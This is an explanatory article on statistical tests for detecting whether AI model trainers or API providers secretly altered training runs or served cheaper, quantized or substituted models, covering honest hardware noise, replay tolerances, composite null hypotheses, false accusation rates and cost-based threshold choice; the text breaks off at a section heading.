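# Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Accusing a Model Trainer or Provider of Tampering

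## What does a test for tampering decide, and how can it be wrong?

A test for tampering is a statistical procedure for deciding whether someone ran the AI computation they claimed to run. The claim may come from a trainer, who says that a particular training job produced a particular model, or from a provider, who sells access to a named model. A verifier, such as a customer, auditor or regulator, repeats part of the work or samples its output and compares the results. The results almost never match exactly, because even correct hardware and software produce small differences, so the verifier needs a rule for how much disagreement is too much. Any such rule will sometimes flag an honest party and sometimes pass a dishonest one.

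Providers would cheat mostly to save money. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes providers who could bill for a large model while serving a smaller one from the same family, or a quantized copy, which stores the model's internal numbers in fewer bits and so needs less memory. For training, *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) addresses a thief who claims to have trained somebody else's model and a hired worker in a shared training job who sends back wrong results.

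### Why two honest runs differ

Computers keep only a fixed number of significant digits and round after every addition, so the order of the additions changes the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an example: adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, but subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. In another example, eight numbers whose exact sum is zero gave 102 different totals over 10,000 random orderings. A neural network consists largely of very long sums, and the low-level programs that compute them on a graphics processor (GPU), known as kernels, split each sum into pieces to keep the chip busy. How they split it can depend on the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server handles together. Batch size varies with traffic, so the additions for the same prompt can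 happen in a different order from one minute to the next. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large Qwen model gave 80 different outputs when sent one prompt 1,000 times with all randomness in the choice of words switched off.

Changing the GPU also changes the order of additions, and sometimes the arithmetic inside the chip. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran seven matrix multiplications through the manufacturer's standard library on three NVIDIA GPU types, and none of the seven gave identical bits on all three. Where the results from two GPUs differed, 88 to 99% of the output numbers were different, but by at most a few millionths of the output's scale. Their kernels fix the order of additions, and removed the differences from the layers they cover. If everyone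 ran such kernels on one agreed set-up, a verifier could check for equality. Karvonen and colleagues expect real deployments to keep mixing GPU types and software, so verifiers would have to tolerate some honest noise, the difference between two correct runs of the same computation.

### Where accusations arise

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps, each computed from a small batch of data. In the proof-of-learning protocol of Jia and colleagues, the trainer keeps a log so that others can replay these steps. Every k steps, the trainer saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of all the weights. The trainer also records which data items went into each step, a cryptographic signature of those items, and settings such as the learning rate. The trainer then encrypts, signs and publishes the log, and is therefore committed to it before anyone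 checks it.

The verifier then looks, within each pass through the dataset, for the segments between checkpoints over which the weights moved furthest. For each of these it loads the starting checkpoint, repeats the k steps on the same data and arrives at weights W′. The log contains the trainer's weights W for the same moment. The verifier accepts the segment if

d(W′, W) ≤ δ

where d is a distance between two sets of weights and δ is the tolerance. In statistical terms d(W′, W) is the test statistic and δ the threshold. One segment over the tolerance fails the whole log.

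The test replays segments instead of the whole run because noise compounds even without tampering. Each step starts from the slightly different weights left by the previous step, and *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) recounts an earlier finding that changing a single bit in the initial weights leads to a vastly different final model. Jia and colleagues measured this effect on a small image classifier trained for 78,000 steps, expressing replay error as a fraction of the distance between two models trained independently from different starting weights. The error was about 0.001 for replaying one step and about 0.96 for replaying the entire run with the same starting weights and data order. Forcing the software into its deterministic mode cut the full-run error to about 0.57, but it slowed training and reduced accuracy by more than a percentage point.

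So δ must be larger than the largest error of an honest replay and smaller than the distance between unrelated models. That range suits a dispute over who owns a model, but it is a poor guide for detecting a trainer who ran nearly all of the stated job and altered a little of it, since the altered weights may be far closer to the honest ones than an unrelated model's would be. A more recent design, *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), narrows the tolerance empirically. The verifier trains a reference model, replays segments of that run and sets the tolerance from the errors. The full procedure, which adds a statistical screen of the training record, rejected between 0 and 4.4% of honest runs on networks of 100,000 to 500,000 weights. These networks are tiny by current standards, so the figures may not carry over to large models.

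**Replaying a provider's output with known weights.** A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives every candidate token a score (a logit), and a sampler picks one with the help of random numbers. If provider and verifier share the seed that generates those numbers, and the verifier has the weights, the choice of token becomes nearly reproducible. In the scheme of Karvonen and colleagues the verifier feeds the prompt and the provider's whole answer through a trusted copy of the model, and for each position computes

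gap = (ℓ[v] + T·g[v]) − (ℓ[c] + T·g[c])

Here c is the token the provider claims, v is the token the trusted copy would have chosen, ℓ is the logit, g is the shared random number for that token, and T is the temperature, which controls how random the output is. When the tokens match, the gap is zero, and over 98% of tokens matched in the experiments. When rounding makes them differ, the two candidates were usually almost tied, so the gap is small. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens into one statistic S and flags the batch if S exceeds a threshold τ.

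In a second version, the provider sends a compressed fingerprint of its activations, the intermediate numbers inside the model, which the verifier recomputes and compares. This is far more sensitive, because activations differ even where the chosen tokens agree. Its scope is narrower, though, because a match shows only that the stated model gives these activations when run over this text, not that the model's sampler produced the text.

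**Sampling text from a black-box API.** Often the verifier gets only text from the provider's API, without the seed or any internal numbers. It then cannot repeat a specific computation and has to compare distributions. One way is to collect many answers from the API and many from a trusted copy of the model, then measure how much the two sets differ. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) does this prompt by prompt for resellers, using a second, trusted endpoint as the reference. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) models tampering as a mixture, in which a gateway sends some fraction ε of requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) falls between this setting and token replay because the audited model's weights are public, so the auditor can compute locally how probable each returned text was.

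### Hypotheses, errors and power

All of these procedures test the same two hypotheses. The null hypothesis is that the party did the work as stated and the results differ only because of honest noise. The alternative is that the party departed from the stated work, for instance by using other weights, lower-precision numbers or a different temperature. For a black-box API, Cai and colleagues write the null as P_actual(y|x) = P_spec(y|x), meaning that for every prompt x, the service's answers y have the same distribution as the advertised model's. In the mixture version, the null is ε = 0 and the alternative is ε > 0.

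The strict equality is a problem because an honest provider using a different GPU violates it slightly, and a test with enough samples would detect the difference. *API-TAIL* therefore uses a composite null consisting of a set of legitimate configurations.

The verifier can go wrong in two directions. Flagging an honest party is a false accusation (statisticians call it a type I error or false positive), and passing a tampered result is missed fraud (a type II error or false negative). Take an invented trial in which a verifier applies one threshold to 1,000 runs known to be honest and 200 in which someone deliberately tampered:

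| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest runs | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| Tampered runs | 170 | 30 | 200 |

The false accusation rate is 20/1,000, or 2%. The probability of missed fraud is 30/200, or 15%, so the power, the probability of flagging a run that did involve tampering, is 85%. Each of these rates uses only its own row, so it doesn't depend on the mix of honest and tampered runs in the trial. In the flagged column, 20 of the 190 runs, or about 10.5%, were honest, but that share would change if the trial had included more or fewer tampered runs.

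A stricter threshold makes fewer false accusations but misses more tampering. Suppose we have 1,000 honest runs and 200 tampered ones. A strict threshold that flags 5 honest runs and 120 tampered ones has a false accusation rate of 0.5% and a power of 60%. A looser threshold that flags 100 honest runs and 192 tampered ones raises these rates to 10% and 96%. The ROC curve plots power against false accusation rate for every possible threshold. A test that flags at random has a curve on the diagonal, where the two rates are equal, while a good test's curve rises steeply at the left edge. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the curve as one number, 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

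The area under the ROC curve (AUC) can mislead anyone who intends to accuse people, since much of the area comes from thresholds that would flag a fifth or a half of honest parties. Karvonen and colleagues therefore score only the part of the curve where the false accusation rate is below 1%. Measured that way, their token test separated a model quantized to 4 bits from honest runs with an AUC above 0.999 after 300 tokens, and their activation test did so after 2 tokens. *API-TAIL* first requires each method to falsely accuse each honest endpoint no more than 10% of the time, then compares the power of the methods that pass. That order is sensible, but the 10% cap is meant for comparing methods in research. An auditor who published accusations at that rate could falsely accuse one in ten honest providers.

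Unlike the false accusation rate, a test's power depends on the kind and amount of tampering. Cai and colleagues ran a standard black-box text-comparison test at a 5% false accusation rate on models that had been swapped for quantized copies. For the smaller models, its power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%. At 5% power, the test flags a provider that swapped the model no more often than an honest one. Classifiers trained to tell the two versions apart by their text scored around 50%, no better than chance, although earlier work had reported about 98% for the same kind of classifier on models from different families.

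Whether a test detects tampering depends on the severity of the attack as well as its kind. Nguyen and colleagues compute several statistics during training, one of which responds to an attack that reverses the sign of some updates. This statistic is proportional to (1 − 2s)², where s is the attack's severity, so it falls to 81% of its value in honest training at s = 0.05 and to zero at s = 0.5. None of the statistical detectors they tried could distinguish real training records from fabricated ones that reuse genuine statistics, and only replaying segments caught the fabrications.

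A test that replays the training log can also miss fraud, because a forged log may pass. Jia and colleagues argued that forging a passing log would take at least as much computation as honest training, but Nguyen and colleagues cite later attacks that did it with less. Power measured only on other kinds of cheating doesn't account for these misses.

### What a p-value and a flag mean

Many tests report a p-value, the probability of a test statistic at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. To compute theirs, Cai and colleagues measure how much the API's answers differ from the reference answers. They then pool the two sets, randomly split the pool back into two sets 1,000 times, and measure the difference each time. The p-value is the share of these splits that give a difference at least as large as the original one. In the invented trial above, a provider whose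 statistic fell exactly on the threshold would have p = 0.02, because 20 of the 1,000 honest runs scored at least that high.

A p-value describes how well the data fit a hypothesis, not the probability that the hypothesis is true. The American Statistical Association's 2016 statement, *The ASA Statement on p-Values: Context, Process, and Purpose*, warns against confusing the two, as someone would by reading a p-value of 0.02 as a 2% chance that the provider is innocent. If an auditor tests 1,000 honest providers, about 20 should have p-values of 0.02 or less. The probability that a flagged provider is guilty also depends on the prior, which is how common tampering was before the test.

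A small p-value may also mean that another assumption behind the calculation is wrong, including an assumption about the verifier's own set-up. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) make this point in general terms in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, and Cooper and colleagues encountered an example. One of their models had a template that inserts the current date into the prompt. When their experiments ran past midnight, supposedly identical set-ups received different prompts, and up to 37.6% of prompts gave diverging answers across GPUs. Fixing the date removed the divergence. A verifier who replayed yesterday's answers with today's date could have mistaken the resulting differences for a swapped model.

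Even when the set-up is right and the departure is real, the test cannot identify the cause. *Null hypothesis significance testing*, a tutorial, explains that a low p-value indicates a misfit with the null but does not favour any one rival explanation. Innocent explanations are common for model providers. Cai and colleagues allow that a provider may substitute a model unintentionally, or because it reroutes requests when a server is overloaded. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and kept the most likely tokens from being sampled, so that Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English prompts. A good test should flag that service, and would be correct to do so, because the provider did not run the computation it claimed to run.

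The table above has no row for such a provider. The 2% false accusation rate covers only correct runs, so it leaves out operators who made a mistake but didn't cheat. If every flag leads to an accusation of fraud, more than 2% of non-cheaters will be accused, and the better the test is at catching bugs, the higher that share will be.

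## What counts as honest, and how many honest runs does a threshold need?

The false accusation rate is the fraction of honest runs that are flagged, so a verifier has to decide which runs count as honest before measuring it. The simplest choice is to use one trusted copy of the model, running with known settings, as the only reference. Any detectable difference from that copy then counts as tampering.

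### Tests against one reference

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, took this approach to language model APIs, and later studies still use their test as a baseline. The auditor sends the same prompts to the API and to the trusted copy and collects several answers to each. For any two answers to the same prompt, let k be the number of positions at which both have the same token. The test statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

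MMD = (mean k within the API's answers) + (mean k within the reference answers) − 2 × (mean k between the two sets)

If both sets come from the same distribution, an API answer resembles a reference answer as much as another API answer, and the MMD is close to zero. To find the threshold, the auditor draws both sets from the trusted copy, computes the MMD, repeats this 1,000 times and takes the 95th percentile. With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized models and models with a watermark, a statistical pattern that a provider hides in the text. Its power was much lower against a copy that used 16-bit numbers. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints, each one provider's service for one model, and flagged 11. Some of these differed more from the published weights than a different model would have.

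The rank-based uniformity test of Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, needs only one API answer per prompt. The auditor generates 100 answers to the same prompt locally and gives every answer a score, which measures how far down the model's own list of likely next tokens its words tend to come. The API's answer then gets a rank r between 0 and 1 among the local ones. If the API serves the same model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the order, so over many prompts the ranks should spread evenly. With the n ranks sorted from smallest to largest, the Cramér–von Mises statistic adds up the squared gaps between them and n evenly spaced points:

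ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

Both tests guarantee a 5% false accusation rate only when a provider's answers have exactly the same distribution as the reference's. Zhu and colleagues ran three models on one type of GPU and tested them against the same models on another. The rank test flagged the honest copies in 5.8 to 9.4% of trials, and the MMD test flagged them in 8.4 to 14.2%. The MMD test also flagged one commercial Mistral endpoint every time because each answer was missing a space at the start. Restoring the space reduced the rate to about 21%.

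### Honest service as a set of configurations

Providers make choices that they rarely document and that change the answers much more than a different GPU does, even though the model stays the same. They set the temperature and may cut off unlikely tokens. Some apply a presence or repetition penalty, which lowers the score of tokens the answer already contains. Some add a system prompt, text that the model reads before the user's request.

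In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared each of five small open-weight models with itself after adding a system message, which was either a single space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant" or about 50 tokens of customer-service instructions. The weights never changed, so all 15 comparisons should have passed. The MMD test flagged 10 and the rank test 8. With only a single space added, the MMD test still flagged three of the five models. Fifteen comparisons on five models give only rough rates, but they are far above 5%. Hidden text of this kind also seems to be common. Wang and colleagues scanned 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers, and found that the token counts of 44% did not match the model's official prompt format.

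An undisclosed temperature causes a similar problem. Cai and colleagues point out that when a service scores slightly below a model's published benchmark results, a high temperature explains the shortfall just as well as a swapped model does.

The null hypothesis therefore has to contain many configurations. Write C for the set of configurations that count as honest and P_c for the distribution of answers under configuration c. The composite null is

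H₀: P_actual = P_c for some c in C

To flag a provider, the auditor has to reject every configuration in C, which means computing a p-value against each one and keeping the largest. Suppose an endpoint's answers give p = 0.001 against the default settings, 0.02 against a lower temperature and 0.30 against a presence penalty. The auditor has to report 0.30 and can't accuse the provider, because a provider using the penalty would produce such answers quite often.

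Statistics can't settle what belongs in C, so the auditor should base it on what the provider promised and publish it with the verdict. *API-TAIL* counts copies with 8-bit and 4-bit weights as legitimate because it looks for a different model behind the API, while Cai and colleagues treat undisclosed quantization as a form of substitution. Under the first definition, a customer who paid for full precision couldn't tell from a pass whether they received it. Including every imaginable setting in C protects honest providers but also makes it easier for a dishonest one to stay below the threshold.

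### How *API-TAIL* sets its threshold

*API-TAIL* is a test for partial substitution, where an endpoint sends some fraction of its requests to a cheaper model. The auditor collects one answer to each of, say, 200 prompts and runs the advertised model over the returned text. At each position t, the model's probabilities at temperature T determine the surprisal s_t of the token that appeared, which is minus the logarithm of its probability. They also determine the average surprisal H_t that a token drawn from the model would have had there, and the variance σ_t² around that average. The score of an answer is

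z(T) = Σ (s_t − H_t) / √(Σ σ_t²)

The score z is the answer's excess surprisal, measured in standard deviations. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 1/2 and two others 1/4 each at every position. In base-2 logarithms, the favourite has a surprisal of 1 and the others 2, so the average is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25. Over 100 positions, the standard deviation is √25 = 5. The model would use the favourite about 50 times. An answer that uses it only 35 times has an excess of 65 × 0.5 − 35 × 0.5 = 15, so z = 3.

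If a provider uses a lower temperature than the auditor assumed, all of its answers are more predictable and all the scores fall together. The auditor removes this shift by trying every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeping the one at which the batch's scores sum closest to zero. Substituted answers barely change the fitted temperature. In one setting it averaged 0.498 for honest traffic and 0.567 when 10% of the answers came from another model. Without this step, the threshold would have to allow for every legitimate temperature, and the power against 10% substitution fell to zero in three of the four settings tested.

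The test statistic K is the number of answers whose score is still above 3 after the alignment. To calibrate the test, the auditor runs the advertised model locally under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, simulates 2,000 honest audits of each, and records each one's 95th percentile of K. The threshold τ is the largest of these percentiles, and the auditor flags an endpoint if K > τ. The false accusation rate is then at most 5% for any configuration in the pool, apart from simulation error.

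If the scores followed a normal distribution exactly, only about 0.27 of 200 honest answers would score above 3 on average, and a threshold of 1 would be enough. The actual thresholds were between 5 and 8. The extra margin allows for real text and unusual but legitimate settings, but it also means that several substituted answers can go unnoticed in a batch of 200.

The evaluation used two advertised models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. Short answers had at most 30 tokens and fixed sampling settings, while long ones had up to 400 tokens and the provider's defaults. The power in this table is for 10% substitution, with the preceding release standing in for Qwen and a cheaper sibling for Gemma:

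| Setting | Threshold (out of 200) | Highest false accusation rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, short answers | 7 | 0.035 | 0.33 |
| Qwen, long answers | 5 | 0.002 | 0.69 |
| Gemma, short answers | 8 | 0.003 | 0.89 |
| Gemma, long answers | 5 | 0.069 | 1.00 |

The false accusation rates come from 26 real endpoints, 17 for Qwen and 9 for Gemma. The highest is 6.9%, above the 5% limit that holds inside the pool, so the guarantee did not hold exactly for providers whose settings the auditor could only guess. These endpoints appear honest from their documentation and a short probe, but nobody outside can inspect the servers to confirm it.

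With more substitutes included, the power was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and setting. Two of the exceptions, at 0.33 and 0.42, involved short answers from the preceding Qwen release. The third involved long answers from the same release, served from the developer's own platform. There, the power against 10% substitution was 0.00 with both 200 and 400 requests, and raising the substituted share to 25% increased it only to 0.07. The same release from another provider, also writing long answers, gave the 0.69 in the table, so an auditor can't quote a power figure for a substitute model without saying how it is served.

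The choice of pool had large effects in both directions. The model developer's own Qwen endpoint applies a presence penalty of about 1.5. When the pool lacked the five penalty configurations, the highest false accusation rate for short Qwen answers rose from 0.035 to 0.269. The 0.269 rate was for the developer's endpoint, so an auditor using that pool would have wrongly accused the developer of not serving its own model in about one audit in four. Another endpoint, which openly adds its own system prompt and is not among the 26, was flagged in 79% of short-answer audits and 99% of long-answer audits, although the pool contained a default system prompt.

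Widening the null can also leave a test with little or no power. Adapted versions of the MMD test and the rank test, when they were calibrated on the same pool with the same maximum rule, flagged almost no honest endpoints in the short-answer settings, but their power against 10% substitution was 0.00.

Auditors can instead use a statistic that changes little across legitimate settings. Wang and colleagues give the model a task, such as scheduling a meeting, and several tools that would all work, and record which tool it picks. They use 20 tasks with 50 requests each, and compute a statistic T, the squared distance between the API's tool frequencies and the reference's. They calibrate T with the kind of permutation test that Cai and colleagues used, randomly relabelling the pooled choices as the API's or the reference's, and flag the endpoint if the real T is above the 95th percentile of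 the relabelled values. They must relabel within each task, because under the null hypothesis the two sources' choices are interchangeable only when the task is the same.

In the experiment with system prompts, this test flagged 1 of the 15 honest comparisons. It also separated all 630 pairs of different models and flagged none of the 36 models compared with themselves. It was less sensitive to partial substitution. When the genuine model handled half of the requests, the endpoint passed the test for both pairs of models that Wang and colleagues tried. The procedure still uses one reference, so the relabelling accounts for chance in the choice of tools but not for settings that shift the choice.

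Passing also gives little evidence about prompts that weren't sampled. For this reason, *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial API resellers, cautions that passing the MMD test does not certify faithful service.

### What zero false flags can establish

Once the verifier has chosen the honest configurations, the number of honest runs limits how small a false accusation rate the verifier can claim. Suppose the true rate is p and n independent honest runs produced no flags. The probability of that outcome is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5%:

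p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because −ln 0.05 is 2.996. The approximation is close except for very small n:

| Honest runs, none flagged | 95% upper bound on the false accusation rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 26 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

The same bound applies to providers. None of *API-TAIL*'s 26 honest endpoints had a false accusation rate above its 10% limit. Even if they were a random sample of honest providers, up to 11% of all honest providers could still have a rate above that limit.

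Some verifiers set the threshold at the highest score among their n honest runs. The next honest run then has a probability of 1/(n + 1) of exceeding it, because each of the n + 1 runs is equally likely to score highest. With 99 honest runs, that probability is 1% averaged over the possible sets of honest runs, but an unlucky set can raise it to 3%.

Adding a safety margin to a threshold doesn't guarantee a particular false accusation rate. *TAO* (2025), a protocol for resolving disputes over neural network computations, records the error percentiles of each operation, takes the largest values across inputs and hardware, and inflates them by a margin. *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (2026), which concerns faulty GPU kernels, sets the tolerance at 1.5 times the 95th percentile of correct runs. The false accusation rate under this second rule depends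 on how quickly large errors become rare. It is about 0.3% if errors follow a bell curve, 1.1% if they have an exponential tail, and 2.2% if errors twice as large are only four times rarer. The paper reports 20 flags in 1,882 correct runs, or 1.1%. The earlier, looser tolerance flagged none of these runs, but it caught only about 73% of the runs with faulty kernels, compared with 82% for the new one.

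### Extrapolating to one in a million

A verifier who runs many checks may want a false accusation rate of one in a million for each, and to show that by counting would take about three million honest runs without a flag. The alternative is to fit a curve to the largest honest scores and extend it. Extreme value theory suggests the form. Above a high level u, the generalized Pareto distribution gives

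P(X > u + y) = ζ · (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where ζ is the share of honest scores above u, σ sets the scale, and ξ sets the shape of the tail. If ξ is negative, the scores have a maximum they can't exceed. If it is positive, the tail is heavy and very large honest scores remain possible.

*Calibrating the Checksum* (Khosla, 2026) applies this method to a check for faulty hardware, which poses the same calibration problem. The check multiplies two large matrices in a 16-bit format, computes the sum of each row of the result in two ways, and flags the product if any row's two sums differ by too much. With 4,096 rows per product, a false-alarm rate of one in a million per product requires a rate of about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per row. Khosla collected about 80 million row differences from 20,000 honest products. A fit to the differences above the 99th percentile gave ξ = −0.078 and a threshold of 3.14 × 10⁻⁶,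 and a fit above the 99.9th percentile gave a threshold of 3.34 × 10⁻⁶. The thresholds differ by about 6%, and Khosla had decided beforehand not to trust the result if they differed by more than a factor of two. A planned third fit failed because the program had saved only the 64 largest differences from each product.

A verifier who reports such a threshold should also state its assumptions. The fitted curve has to keep its shape beyond the data, and here the target event is about 50 times rarer than one in 80 million. The rows also have to be independent for the conversion from a per-row rate to a per-product rate to be valid. Khosla counted the rows above the 99th percentile in each product and found a variance of 39.93, close to the 40.55 expected from independent rows. That supports independence at the 99th percentile but can't confirm it for much rarer events. The accused party's honest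 noise also has to come from the same distribution as the noise in the calibration runs. Khosla used one type of GPU and warns against applying the threshold to other hardware.

Khosla's own records also give reason to doubt the result. The largest difference in an earlier set of 2,000 honest products was 3.25 × 10⁻⁶, which is above the final threshold. If the rate were really one in a million, the probability of seeing even one such product among 2,000 would be about 0.2%. A one-in-a-million threshold should lie above nearly every maximum from 2,000 honest products, as the one from the 99.9th percentile does. Khosla's final threshold instead lies between the maximum of the earlier set and that of a smaller set of 500 products, which Khosla finds reassuring. Either the earlier set differed in some way that Khosla does not describe, or the true rate is higher than one in a million. Before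 relying on an extrapolated rate, a verifier should test it against honest runs that were not used in the fit.

### Pairs, tokens and layers from the same run

The 3/n bound assumes n independent comparisons, but pairs that share a run are not independent. Ten honest training runs form 45 pairs. If no pair exceeds the tolerance, treating all 45 as independent gives an exact upper bound of about 6%. But each run appears in nine pairs, so one run on an unusual GPU would affect all nine. At most five pairs can avoid sharing a run, and zero flags in five comparisons gives an exact upper bound of 45%.

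Tokens from one answer share a prompt, a server and a software version. A standard approximation says how much this matters. Suppose a verifier takes m measurements from each of R runs and any two measurements from the same run have correlation ρ. For estimating an average, they carry as much information as

mR / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent measurements. With 100 runs of 1,000 tokens each, a correlation of only 0.01 reduces 100,000 measurements to about 9,100, and a correlation of 0.5 reduces them to about 200. For the question of how often the verifier flags an honest run, the sample size is 100 however many tokens each run contains.

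Layers depend on each other even more directly, because each layer takes the previous layer's output as input, so an early rounding difference reaches all the later ones. Checkpoints from one training run inherit noise in the same way. Khosla's rows were almost uncorrelated, but Khosla filled the matrices with independent random numbers, and a real model's activations have far more structure.

Simulated audits can also overstate the sample size. *API-TAIL* bases its rates on 4,000 simulated audits per endpoint, all drawn from the same 1,000 test prompts, which are enough for only five audits of 200 prompts without reuse. The figure of 0.069 therefore summarizes the collected answers precisely, but it is a less precise estimate of how often audits would flag the same endpoint next month.

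Permutation tests have the same weakness, since the relabelling treats each answer as a separate draw. If all 50 requests for a task arrive in one burst and reach a single oddly configured machine, the answers share the effects of that configuration. The relabelled data then understate how much honest services vary, and the test flags too many honest services. An auditor can reduce the problem by spreading requests over several days. When calibrating a threshold, the verifier should also collect honest runs across GPU types, software versions and dates, much as Karvonen and colleagues pool several honest configurations.

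### The LOGIC acceptance rule

Shared data can also change what a p-value means. *LOGIC* (Singh, 2025) describes a protocol for a network in which independent GPU operators are paid to answer requests. The operator returns the log-probabilities of the most likely candidates for each token it generates. The verifier picks some positions at random, recomputes these log-probabilities with the claimed model on the same text, and keeps the candidates that appear on both lists. It then compares the operator's values with its own using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. The test plots the share of values at or below each level for each set, and finds the largest vertical gap D between the two curves. It converts D into a p-value, and the verifier accepts the operator if p is at least 0.95.

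If p were an ordinary p-value, this rule would reject 95% of honest operators, because a valid p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 when the null hypothesis is true, so it would reach 0.95 only 5% of the time. In Singh's experiments, though, honest operators always had p above 0.999. An operator using an 8-bit version of the model got about 0.150, and one using a smaller model got about 0.006.

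Honest operators get such high results because both sides scored the same candidate tokens in the same contexts. An honest operator's numbers differ from the verifier's only by tiny rounding differences, so the two curves almost coincide. The test's formula assumes that each side drew its own data, in which case the curves would differ by chance. Because that assumption fails here, the result measures how close the two sets are on a scale from 0 to 1, and it does not give the probability of any outcome for honest operators.

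The p = 0.95 cutoff corresponds to D√(n/2) ≈ 0.52, where D is the largest gap between the two curves and n is the number of values in each set. Singh's experiment used up to 40 positions with ten candidates each, so n is about 400, and the rule accepts an operator if the curves are never more than about 3.7 percentage points apart. The largest gap was about 8 points for the 8-bit model and about 12 for the smaller model.

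A fixed cutoff of 0.95 therefore becomes stricter as the verifier samples more values. The tolerance is about 7.4 points with 100 values, which is close to the distance of the 8-bit model, and about 0.7 points with 10,000. The real differences between honest GPUs don't shrink with more samples, so a verifier who takes more samples could start rejecting honest operators.

Zhu and colleagues saw the same effect in a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test they built for comparison. It also used the same prompts on both sides, and it flagged honest copies on another GPU in at most 0.4% of trials, where the nominal rate was 5%. The low rate reduced its power, which averaged 0.017 over all substitution rates against a 4-bit version of Gemma, compared with 0.392 for the rank test. Singh's high cutoff recovers some of the lost power, but its false accusation rate has to be estimated from honest runs, and the reported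 runs cover two types of GPU. The network has had up to 10,000 GPUs, from laptops to data centres, and estimating a rate for those operators would require honest runs on the hardware they use.

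## How should the costs of error and the prior probability of cheating set the threshold?

Calibration gives the false accusation rate for each threshold, but the verifier still has to choose a rate. One standard method is to set a maximum acceptable false accusation rate and use the most powerful test within that limit. The other is to assign a cost to each kind of error and pick the threshold with the lowest expected cost. The two methods can lead to very different thresholds on the same evidence.

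### Two rules for choosing a threshold

The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson worked out the theory behind the fixed limit in 1933. Both rules rely on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a result x is under tampering than under honest noise:

LR(x) = P(x | tampering) / P(x | honest noise)

Neyman and Pearson proved that, when both hypotheses are fully specified, the most powerful test under a given limit on the false accusation rate flags the results with the highest likelihood ratios, P(x | tampering) / P(x | honest noise). Flagging a result x adds P(x | honest noise) to the false accusation rate and P(x | tampering) to the power. The verifier therefore gets the most power by flagging results in descending order of this ratio until the false accusation rate reaches the limit.

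Suppose a hypothetical audit counts atypical answers in a batch of 200, as *API-TAIL* does. An honest endpoint returns two on average, and one that cheats in a particular way returns ten. If both counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, the likelihood ratio of a count k is 5^k × e^(−8). A count of five is about equally probable under both hypotheses, and each further atypical answer multiplies the ratio by five. If the false accusation rate is limited to 5%, the auditor flags counts of six or more, which gives a false accusation rate of 1.7% and a power of 93%. Flagging a count of five as well would raise the false accusation rate to 5.3%.

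The expected-cost rule needs three more numbers. Let π be the prior, C_F the cost of accusing an honest party and C_M the cost of missing a fraud. By Bayes' rule, once the verifier has seen x, the expected cost of accusing is proportional to C_F × (1 − π) × P(x | honest noise), and the expected cost of staying silent is proportional to C_M × π × P(x | tampering). Accusing is cheaper when

LR(x) > (C_F / C_M) × (1 − π) / π

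If the prior probability of cheating is 1% and a false accusation is ten times as harmful as a missed fraud, the likelihood ratio must exceed 10 × 99 = 990 to justify an accusation. In the invented audit, the likelihood ratio is 655 for a count of nine and 3,276 for a count of ten, so the auditor should accuse at a count of ten or more.

This table applies several thresholds to 10,000 audited endpoints, of which 100 cheat. The total cost is in units of one missed fraud.

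| Accuse from a count of | False accusation rate | Power | Honest endpoints accused | Cheats missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.7% | 93% | 164 | 7 | 1,647 |
| 8 | 0.11% | 78% | 11 | 22 | 131 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 54% | 0.5 | 46 | 50 |
| 12 | 0.0001% | 30% | 0.01 | 70 | 70 |
| Never accuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The best test under a 5% limit on the false-positive rate has an expected loss 16 times that of accusing nobody. It catches nearly every cheat, but cheating is so rare that the harm from false accusations far outweighs the benefit.

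There is still a strong argument for the fixed limit, since it needs neither a prior nor agreed costs and protects every honest party equally, whatever the others do. The expected-cost rule can treat honest parties badly when cheating is common. If the two errors cost the same and 90% of endpoints cheat, the likelihood ratio needed to accuse falls to 1/9. The auditor then accuses at a count of four or more, and an honest endpoint has a 14% chance of being accused, because so many of its competitors cheat. A verifier can avoid both problems by computing the two thresholds and using the stricter one.

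### The matching point on the ROC curve

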